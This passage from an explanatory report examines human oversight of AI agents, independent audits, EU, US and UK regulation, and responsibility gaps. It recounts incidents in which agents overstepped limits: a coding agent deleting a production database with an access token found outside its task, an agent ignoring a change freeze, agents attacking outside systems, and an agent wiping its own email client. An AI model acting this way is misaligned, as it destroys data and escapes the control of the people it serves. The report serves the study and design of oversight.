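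All these rates are assumptions, so a deployer would have to measure its own. It should measure the reviewer's rate on the harmful actions that the filter flags, since those may be the obvious ones. Letting 44% through is hard to defend when an action could do serious and permanent harm to a stranger, and the deployer should consider removing the agent's permission to take that action.

### How people supervise agents at work

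Two works from 2026 suggest that careful reviewers are hard to find and even harder to keep. Neither work measured how many harmful actions reviewers stop or how often people approve requests without reading them.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents for work several times a week. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

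The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that redirecting an agent halfway through a task did not work, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished code. They found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, and whenever they asked for a correction, they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Many took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when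 the answers agreed.

One developer read and approved every line of code in serious projects because colleagues relied on the developer to explain in meetings how it worked. This is only one interview, but it fits the idea that people oversee an agent more carefully when they expect to answer for what it does.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most were experienced programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble. That seems likely, although the study relies on what developers said about their own habits and cannot measure how many errors their shortcuts let through. The finding that developers could mostly do without live monitoring may not apply to agents that work for hours or days, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

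Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They may also lose their skill at the task from lack of practice, which makes mistakes harder to recognise. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar effect an irony of automation, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

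If so, the reviewer's 70% catch rate in the example would fall over time. If it fell to 35%, she and the filter together would stop only 28% of harmful actions. She might still spend two hours a day on 60 requests, so her manager would see no change unless someone tested her.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on existing research. Approval fatigue is consistent with long-established research on people who supervise machines. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. It includes a preliminary finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays differs from supervising an agent. Passi worked on both 2026 papers, and the position paper relies on the interviews for part of its account of coding agents, so neither paper independently supports the other.

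Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions and to help overseers catch up on what an agent has been doing. They want deployers to rotate overseers, keep their skills up and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures take up some of the time an agent saves, but that may be reasonable where a mistake would harm strangers.

The same evidence supports relying less on human judgement. A deployer can withhold permissions the agent doesn't need and make it easier to undo the mistakes people miss.

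### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in the original account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database.

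The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* recounts that the agent had run into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume and creating it again. To do this it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from a British accountancy body, says that Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing, and that the deletion took nine seconds. That left him too little time to use his authority to stop it.

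Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Crane thought he had done this. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data, and he writes that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created it. An agent can use any permission its token grants, including those the deployer did not intend. Crane could have found the fault by trying to delete a volume that contained nothing important with the token.

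The deletion also couldn't be reversed at first. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway acknowledges that when a program requested the same deletion, it took effect immediately and couldn't be undone. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes. An overseer now has two days to notice and cancel a deletion, instead of nine seconds to stop it.

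Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway had already built the protection for people using its website, who can at least read a warning, but not for programs, which can act in seconds.

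An undo feature also protects only against the actions its designers anticipated. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later thread on the forum, a children's education business asked for the same data recovery as PocketOS. It had erased its data with a command inside the database, without deleting the volume that held it. The reply described the two cases as very different scenarios, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. A deployer therefore needs to test recovery from each kind of deletion its agent can carry out, and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

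Crane proposes that destructive operations should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. *Claude Opus 4.6 Cursor Agent Goes Rogue* (2026), a blog post that quotes him, lists typing the volume's name, a text message and an email among his suggestions. The principle is sound, but not all the examples satisfy it, because an agent can type a name, and one that runs a mailbox can answer a confirmation email. The confirmation has to go through a channel that the agent cannot use, to a person with authority over the thing at risk. Shapira lacked that authority when she confirmed Ash's reset.

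An earlier deletion shows why a spoken or written rule is not enough. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent was still technically able to make them. During a freeze, the deployer should withdraw the agent's permission to change live data.

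### Setting limits before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that much of the overseer's work should happen before the agent starts. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour from students, journalists and collaborators. She loses the benefit of having an agent if she approves each reply, but if she only reviews general patterns occasionally, she may discover a harmful one after the damage has added up.

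They conclude that she should set what they call a normative agenda in advance. This agenda consists of rules, limits and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to her. For example, she might forbid the agent to share unpublished results outside the group and require it to pass on every message from a journalist. After each period of work, she examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. She still intervenes during the work, but mainly when one of her conditions is met.

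The argument draws on supervisory control, Thomas Sheridan's account of how people manage automated machines. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore put more weight on planning and teaching before the agent acts, and on learning afterwards.

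They also want the agent to respond to a person's broader reasons as well as her immediate instructions. One of their examples is a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but drives as fast as it can, although its passenger's plan was to get home safely. A mailbox agent could make a similar mistake by sending a journalist a clear, polite and accurate answer that includes the group's unpublished findings.

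The argument is weakest where it depends on people foreseeing harms. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits based on failures they had imagined or already encountered. Whoever wrote the PocketOS agent's instructions had foreseen that it might do irreversible damage, and included a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", which manage versions of code. The agent later wrote that it had broken this rule, but it had deleted the database through Railway, which the quoted rule did not mention.

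Revising the agenda after each failure works well for frequent, minor mistakes, such as accepting meetings at the wrong time, but it does not help the first person whose medical details the agent sends to a stranger. Telling the agent to ask when it is uncertain doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to recognise that it is uncertain, and the February agents often failed to do so.

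Stating broader values may cover harms that nobody listed. An agent that reliably protected confidentiality would refuse to leak private details however a stranger asked for them, but Jarvis refused only when the request was direct. Unless a deployer has evidence that an agent applies a value consistently, the deployer needs limits that work even when the agent fails to apply it.

Limits on access require less foresight than rules about particular harms. Writing a deny list of forbidden actions means thinking of each danger, while writing an allow list, which blocks everything not on it, mainly requires knowing what the agent's job involves. If the mailbox agent can write only to addresses that have already contacted the business, it cannot email a journalist who hasn't, whatever leads it to try. But an allow list of addresses would not stop it from sending one customer's details to another.

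Allow lists also block useful work, so deployers will be tempted to widen them. The six agencies describe a purchasing agent that is given broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid delays. Nobody reviews these permissions after setup, and an attacker who compromises one of the agent's minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments. Temporary permissions that expire after each task would reduce this risk.

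Anticipatory oversight is a better basis for supervising a busy agent than approving thousands of actions, but it should not be the only protection for outsiders. The mailbox agent could sort messages and write drafts freely, within an allow list. The software could hold routine replies for ten minutes so that an employee or a monitor could stop them. A person could approve any message with an attachment or a financial promise. Fewer decisions would then depend on someone having foreseen everything, or on an employee paying attention all day.

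### From voluntary practices to Article 14

In December 2023, before agents came into wide use, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed many of these measures in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper's seven practices include checking whether an agent suits a task, limiting what it can do, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring it automatically and keeping the ability to shut it down. The paper presents them as starting points for discussion, with many details still to settle.

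Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

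These requirements cover much of the information and means that an overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. An overseer can also disregard a score on a screen more easily than an email the agent has already sent. Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight arguably meets Article 14. Deployers of fast agents may have few other ways to comply, but a list of untested rules would satisfy the Article formally without providing real oversight.

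The EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk uses, including those in employment, credit and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*. The duties will then probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that answers ordinary customer emails, even though it could still give away a customer's bank details.

The guidance from the six agencies applies more widely and is much more specific about agents than Article 14, but it has no legal force. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced it on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived passwords with ones that expire when a job ends, preventing agents from changing their own permissions, and having a person review any request to delete logs. They also recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past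 its safeguards, including human approval. Such tests could show whether overseers resist automation bias, which they should be able to do under Article 14.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their advice on approving high-impact actions still matters, because a task that seems low-risk can lead to one. The PocketOS agent turned a technical problem into the loss of a live database because it found a token with excessive permissions. Deployers therefore have to judge risk by everything the agent can access, as well as by its assigned task.

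## Oversight by auditors, evaluators and regulators

A company that supervises its own agents also decides how thoroughly to look for problems. It holds the records of what the agents did, pays for the tests and earns money from releasing the product. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to the agents' message board and let the run continue. People outside the company could not object because they did not know about the decision.

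Companies sometimes check themselves thoroughly, but outsiders cannot count on it. Anthropic's review of its own test runs uncovered break-ins that two of the victims had missed. However, the company began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it decided what the review would cover.

A business with a mailbox agent faces the same conflict on a smaller scale. Suppose the manager who bought the agent also decides whether to test its reviewer with planted emails. A bad result would mean hiring more staff or cutting the agent's permissions, so even an honest manager could keep putting the test off.

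### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who grants it access to the system and who decides what it may publish. A firm with no financial stake in a developer may still lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report, and an evaluator that works for free may see only what the developer shows it.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory normally chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat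 some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much choice or payment mattered by itself. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than an agent's conduct, which may vary between runs. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust audits when the developer hires its own auditor and nobody repeats the work.

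Access can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR and Hugging Face disagreed about why OpenAI's agents attacked, and only METR could read the agents' chains of thought. An evaluator who sees only a finished product may likewise find a failure but misjudge its cause.

The right to publish matters most to outsiders, because a confidential report helps only the company that receives it. Some secrecy is reasonable, such as withholding details of an attack that still works. A good contract would let the company delay publication of such details but not suppress the overall finding, and would let the evaluator say that something has been left out.

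### Tests, audits, certificates and inspections

Testers run the agent and observe what it does, such as whether it gives a customer's address to a stranger who keeps asking. Auditors compare an organisation's practices and records with a standard. For example, if a business's policy says that a person must approve every attachment, an auditor might check whether the business follows that policy and whether its logs record the approvals.

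A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation met a standard on a particular date. It is usually based on tests or audits, so its value depends on how good they were and on whether the agent has changed since. In an inspection, a public authority uses legal powers to demand records or access, and can usually impose a penalty if it finds a breach.

Auditors and testers can each miss problems the other would catch. An auditor might have approved the PocketOS agent's written instructions, while a test of the agent's token would have exposed its excessive permissions. But a tester might never learn that the company's only recent backups were stored beside the database, which an auditor could find out by asking.

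### Voluntary commitments by developers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could observe training and internal tests as well as finished products. This would help with cases like the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a pre-release check would have come too late or never taken place.

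Working inside a company also has drawbacks. Evaluators who share an office with developers for months may find it harder to criticise them, and the company can ask the evaluators to leave. A pledge to embed evaluators is therefore much more useful if the contract protects their funding, their access and their right to publish.

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

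Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also promise that their models will not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, so the accord covers agents.

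The outside auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This task is narrower than it may sound, because a control can operate as intended and still be inadequate. For example, before July, OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on its hacking tests. An auditor who checked only whether the monitors worked where OpenAI used them could have missed their absence from those tests.

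The accord does little to secure the auditor's independence. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and none of its four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's report. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against.

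The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and at a Senate hearing the next day Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He is legally correct, but the accord could still have some effect, because a director who receives an auditor's warning can no longer claim that nobody told the board.

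METR's president, Chris Painter, warned in testimony at the same hearing that agents act so quickly and so often that people frequently cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what the most advanced models can do, how well their safeguards work and what incidents occur.

METR depends on access to company data, so it has an interest in greater openness. But Painter's account of supervision fits the mailbox agent, which takes 3,000 actions a day, too many for one person to review in full. If AI monitors do most of the supervision, outside evaluators need to test the monitors too, for example by planting harmful actions. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

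An executive order that Trump signed in June asks for a month of US government access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. A month allows time for many short tests, but not for repeated trials of an agent that works for weeks at a time.

### Outside checks backed by law

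The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those developed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

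A developer that refuses this access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore choose the evaluator and compel access, while the White House Accord provides for neither. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so outsiders may not see everything its experts find. These powers cover the developer's model, but national authorities are mainly responsible for supervising the systems that other businesses build on it.

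Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have a defence against some injury claims. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer the most lenient certifier. The rigour of certification would therefore depend largely on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

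AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would let the public report their misconduct. The bill addresses a weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed, although an enrolled auditor could still depend on the company that hires it. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so anyone relying on either bill should check whether it became law and in what form.

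| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Access and publication | Whom it reaches | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer invites them | Both depend on the developer's agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI | None specific to the pledge |
| White House Accord | The developer hires an auditor | The developer grants access; reports go to its board | Six signatories | None |
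| EU powers over general-purpose models | The Commission, which may appoint experts | The Commission can demand access but must protect trade secrets | Developers that supply models in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK regulators' existing powers | The regulator investigates | The regulator can demand information and may publish its decisions | Businesses under each regulator's rules, including deployers | Depends on the law; up to 10% of turnover for consumer-law breaches |

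### Who checks a small deployer's agent

Suppose a car-rental business with ten employees runs the mailbox agent. The embedded evaluators, the accord's auditors and the Commission's experts would all examine the company that trained the agent's model. None of them would find out that the business had connected the agent to its whole customer database, or that the employee who approves its emails doesn't read them.

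Checks on the developer still help the business's customers, because a model that resists manipulation is safer with access to any mailbox. But many failures, including the loss of Ash's email client and PocketOS's database, depended on how someone had set up the agent. An evaluator can approve a model without knowing which tools and permissions thousands of deployers will give it.

Four UK regulators believe existing law already covers much of this: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces their joint statement, which they published on 30 October and followed with a letter to ministers on 16 November.

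The statement concerns personal agents, which act for consumers, for example by buying things. But its main legal point applies more widely: an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). The car-rental business therefore cannot avoid its duties under data-protection or consumer law by blaming the agent.

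One agent may fall under several sets of rules. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports the DRCF regulators' own example of a retail assistant that raises concerns for all four of them. A harmed customer then has more than one place to complain, but each regulator might leave the case to another.

Data-protection law comes closest to protecting outsiders. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an agent with access to an inbox may process personal data about correspondents who have never used the service. Before switching on that access, the organisations involved should work out what data the agent needs and how to inform those people. In the ICO blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) likewise expects organisations to reduce risks to the wider public as well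 as to users.

When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) held talks with the company, which then changed its consumer terms. Meta also agreed to let the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) monitor Muse and to report to the ICO as the product develops. On 24 November, the CMA said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice.

The regulators acted quickly in this case, but a global company launching a famous product is easy to notice. They are unlikely to talk to every car-rental business that connects an agent to its email. The ICO may hear about such a business only when someone complains, and a person whose details the agent leaked may never find out.

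Regulators watch financial firms more closely. The FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible even when another company supplies the agent, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had already deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The FCA's chief executive told MPs in October that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

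Others doubt that existing rules are enough. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and experts accuse the UK government of failing to deliver regulation based on human rights. They support a parliamentary committee that called for measures including an effective remedy for people harmed by AI. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared when the campaigners and experts wrote on 1 December.

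The regulators and their critics may both be right. Existing law requires the car-rental business to protect its customers' data, but has few rules on how to test an agent or who should check the test. If nobody checks compliance, the duty may still deter careless deployers, but it does little to protect customers before their data leaks.

A proposed EU law would add duties for some deployers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Commission's proposal of 11 November covers businesses that offer consumers an agent able to make contracts. A consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain ones or none. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. They would protect the consumer who uses the agent, but not a stranger who emails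 a company's mailbox.

### When an audit certifies only paperwork

The French breast implant maker PIP is a strong example for critics of audits. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system for more than a decade. PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, whose visits it knew about in advance. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, although they had to act on signs of trouble.

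An audit of an agent could fail in the same way. A deployer might show the auditor a policy that requires human approval and a log full of approvals, even though nobody read the emails before approving them. The deployer might also narrow the agent's permissions for the week of the audit. The EU responded to the PIP scandal by requiring surprise audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices. Evaluators of agents could similarly send harmful test emails to the working mailbox without telling staff the dates in advance, using invented customer data so that a mistake hurts nobody.

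Legal duties to commission audits also have little effect if nobody enforces them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and the law largely lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so neither the researchers nor an ordinary job applicant could tell how many were breaking the law.

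### Rules that age and costs that favour large firms

Agents change faster than regulators usually write rules. The ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027, months after Muse reached the UK. The law firm Wiggin reports that one lesson the DRCF drew from consulting businesses was that "Speed is outpacing assurance". The DRCF suggests releasing capabilities gradually so that people can monitor them in real time.

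Rules about results stay useful longer than rules about methods. A ban on giving one customer's bank details to another will still make sense for a new model, while a requirement to pass a particular benchmark may soon be useless. Regulators can also require new checks when an agent changes. Legal 500's article on Muse suggests contract terms that require notice, testing or approval when an update gives an agent access to new data, connects it to another service or removes a confirmation step. Any of these changes could make an earlier audit irrelevant, even if the product's name stays the same.

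Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A large developer could easily afford the roughly $50,000 that 300 long, realistic test runs can cost, but a car-rental business with ten employees could not justify it. The six large companies that signed the White House Accord will also meet to set standards and best practices, and they may unintentionally choose standards that suit companies like themselves.

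A sensible way to limit the burden of audits would be to scale the checks to what an agent can reach and whether people can undo its mistakes. The software maker could pay once for a thorough test of its product, and each deployer would then check only its own permissions, approval steps and backups. The US Congress limited the burden of financial audits by exempting smaller companies. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it required listed companies to have auditors assess their internal financial controls, and in 2010 it permanently exempted the smaller ones. Exempting small deployers of AI agents altogether would be harder to defend, because a small business's agent can leak thousands of records.

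### Evaluators who depend on access

An evaluator that works by invitation may soften its conclusions or avoid awkward questions if it could lose future access over a critical report, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has. The UK government also relies largely on developers' cooperation when it evaluates models, and developers can decline to take part. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check developers, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he has offered companies evaluation by AISI.

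Voluntary access has still produced useful results. CAISI found the combination of flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and METR published findings about the Hugging Face attack that were uncomfortable for OpenAI. Invited evaluators can therefore be critical, but these cases do not show how many problems remain undiscovered when developers refuse access. An authority with a legal right of access, like the Commission's, does not need the developer's permission, provided that it has enough skilled people to use that right.

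Outside evaluators also need supervision. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, yet its agents acted against strangers for three days before anyone noticed. An evaluator with deep access is also an attractive target for thieves, since it may hold unreleased models or details of unrepaired flaws. Any law that gives evaluators access should also require them to isolate their tests, monitor them live and notify anyone their agents reach.

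## Is anyone responsible when an agent acts unexpectedly?

A developer may test an agent, an auditor may approve its controls and a deployer may supervise it, and the agent can still do something harmful that none of them wanted or expected. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that in a growing number of cases nobody would be responsible for such harm. He wrote about learning machines such as lifts and toy robots, but people now apply his argument to AI agents.

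### The argument from foresight and control

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where people are responsible for what they control. If a woman burns down her house while using a candle properly, she is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because she had no control over the explosion.

A machine that learns from its surroundings may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office building, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The argument runs as follows:

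1. A person is responsible for an act only if she could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control this act.
3. The harm still calls for someone to answer for it.
4. Therefore someone ought to answer for the harm, but nobody fairly can.

The conclusion describes a responsibility gap. By control, Matthias means that a person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

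Agents built on language models differ a little from Matthias's lift. The model usually stays fixed while the agent runs, although the agent may rewrite its memory and instructions, as Ash could in the February study. But nobody wrote the model's behaviour as a list of rules, so people have to infer it from tests, as Matthias said of neural networks in general. His argument therefore still applies, except that a deployer can keep using the version it tested and lock the agent's memory and instruction files.

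Premise 3 needs more support than it may seem to. Matthias describes a case where nobody has to answer for the harm. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Harm from an agent seems different because someone chose to run the agent, usually to save time or money, among people who had not agreed to the risk. But the person who made that choice might be the one to answer for the harm, which makes premise 2 harder to defend.

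### Who could have prevented Ash's reset

Ash wiped its own email client in a failed attempt to delete a secret. At least four parties contributed to the loss, so the incident is a good test of premise 2.

Natalie Shapira, the non-owner, asked for the deletion and approved the reset. She could foresee that the reset would remove something, and she could have said no, so Premise 2 is false in her case. She deserves little blame, since the study encouraged participants to try to break the agents. In an ordinary business, a customer who accepts an agent's offer to reset an account could reasonably assume that the business allows it.

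Chris Wendler, who owned the agent Ash, didn't know about the plan and couldn't have stopped it at the time. But he had some control beforehand over Ash's tools and permissions, and over who could write to it. Anyone who gives an agent broad powers and opens it to strangers can expect it to break something. The researchers wanted to observe such failures, but a business that made the same choices with its customers' correspondence would have much less excuse.

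The researchers had disregarded the security advice from OpenClaw's makers and lifted the software's default limits on tools. In Matthias's account, an operating manual transfers control to the operator by explaining what to expect, so an owner who ignores it takes on more of the responsibility. The makers could perhaps have required the owner's approval for destructive commands, but the researchers might have switched off that requirement too.

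Moonshot AI, which developed Ash's model, knew nothing about Wendler or his mailbox. It could foresee in general that a model might propose a drastic plan or give in to someone who kept insisting, and it had some control over this through training. But nobody has shown what training would have prevented the reset, so Moonshot's responsibility is the hardest to establish.

Premise 2 is true of the last three only if "this act" means the exact sequence of events. Each could foresee something similar and make it less likely, so several people seem partly responsible for Ash's reset. Shapira and colleagues leave the question of fault open, but they note that people tend to treat the owner as responsible even though the agents do not reliably behave as if they answer to the owner.

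The gap would be more plausible if the story were slightly different. Suppose Ash had wiped the client without asking anyone, and Wendler had followed the security advice, installed a delete tool and tested the agent for weeks. Shapira would then have had no reason to expect a reset, and nobody else would have been obviously careless. Matthias's argument has to be judged on cases like this one.

### When one agent sets off another

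In February, a non-owner asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux, on Discord. According to Shapira and colleagues, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did not intervene, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes. The non-owner had hoped to start an endless conversation, but could hardly have foreseen that Flux would publish its code. Wendler owned both agents, so at least one person could have restricted what they posted.

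Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to two different businesses. Suppose a car manufacturer's agent misreads a safety notice and emails a car-rental business to say that one model of van is dangerous. The rental business's mailbox agent cancels every booking for that van, and a family has no way to move house the next day. The manufacturer's staff did not know that the other agent could cancel bookings, and the rental staff never saw the warning, so nobody could see both the mistake and the permission that made it harmful.

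*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "downstream principle" for such chains, under which whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it and acting on it. A model's output, however inappropriate, takes effect only if the agent software carries it out. The principle is meant to describe causal responsibility, so it does not by itself settle who deserves blame, but it does identify the point at which someone could have prevented the harm. The rental business could have required a person to confirm mass cancellations, even if it knew nothing about the manufacturer's agent.

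The principle would be unfair if it excused the sender, because a manufacturer that lets an agent issue safety warnings without review can expect people to act on them. If the warning had been forged, most of the blame would belong to the forger, even though the rental business should have checked it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that an agent may commit a crime that no one is responsible for, because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over it. They do lack complete control, but responsibility does not require it. A manager cannot completely control her staff, nor a dog owner a dog, yet either may be at fault for failing to prevent harm. When many parties share control, though, each may have so little that blaming any of them severely would be unfair. This is known as the problem of many hands.

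### Ways to close the gap

One reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drive. Similarly, a deployer may be to blame for giving an agent too much access, even if she could not have stopped what it did next. Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative.

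Tracing works well against reckless deployers. If the deployer was careful, it leads back only to a reasonable decision. Whether the decision was reasonable depends partly on whether she needed an agent at all. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines for tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration, but a car-rental business can answer email without one.

A related reply is that people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not its details, to be responsible for it. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked is at fault when a customer slips, even though she could not have known which customer would. Matthias objects that statistical knowledge does not help to assign responsibility, because it cannot guarantee that a machine won't make errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't be sure how it will turn out. A deployer who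 knows that her agent leaks private data in one email out of 1,000 knows the risk she is exposing her customers to.

If the kind of harm is described very broadly, this reply would make deployers responsible for every harm an agent causes, because everyone can foresee that an agent might do something bad. A better standard is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "The agent may show one customer's messages to another" suggests restricting which messages the agent can open for each request.

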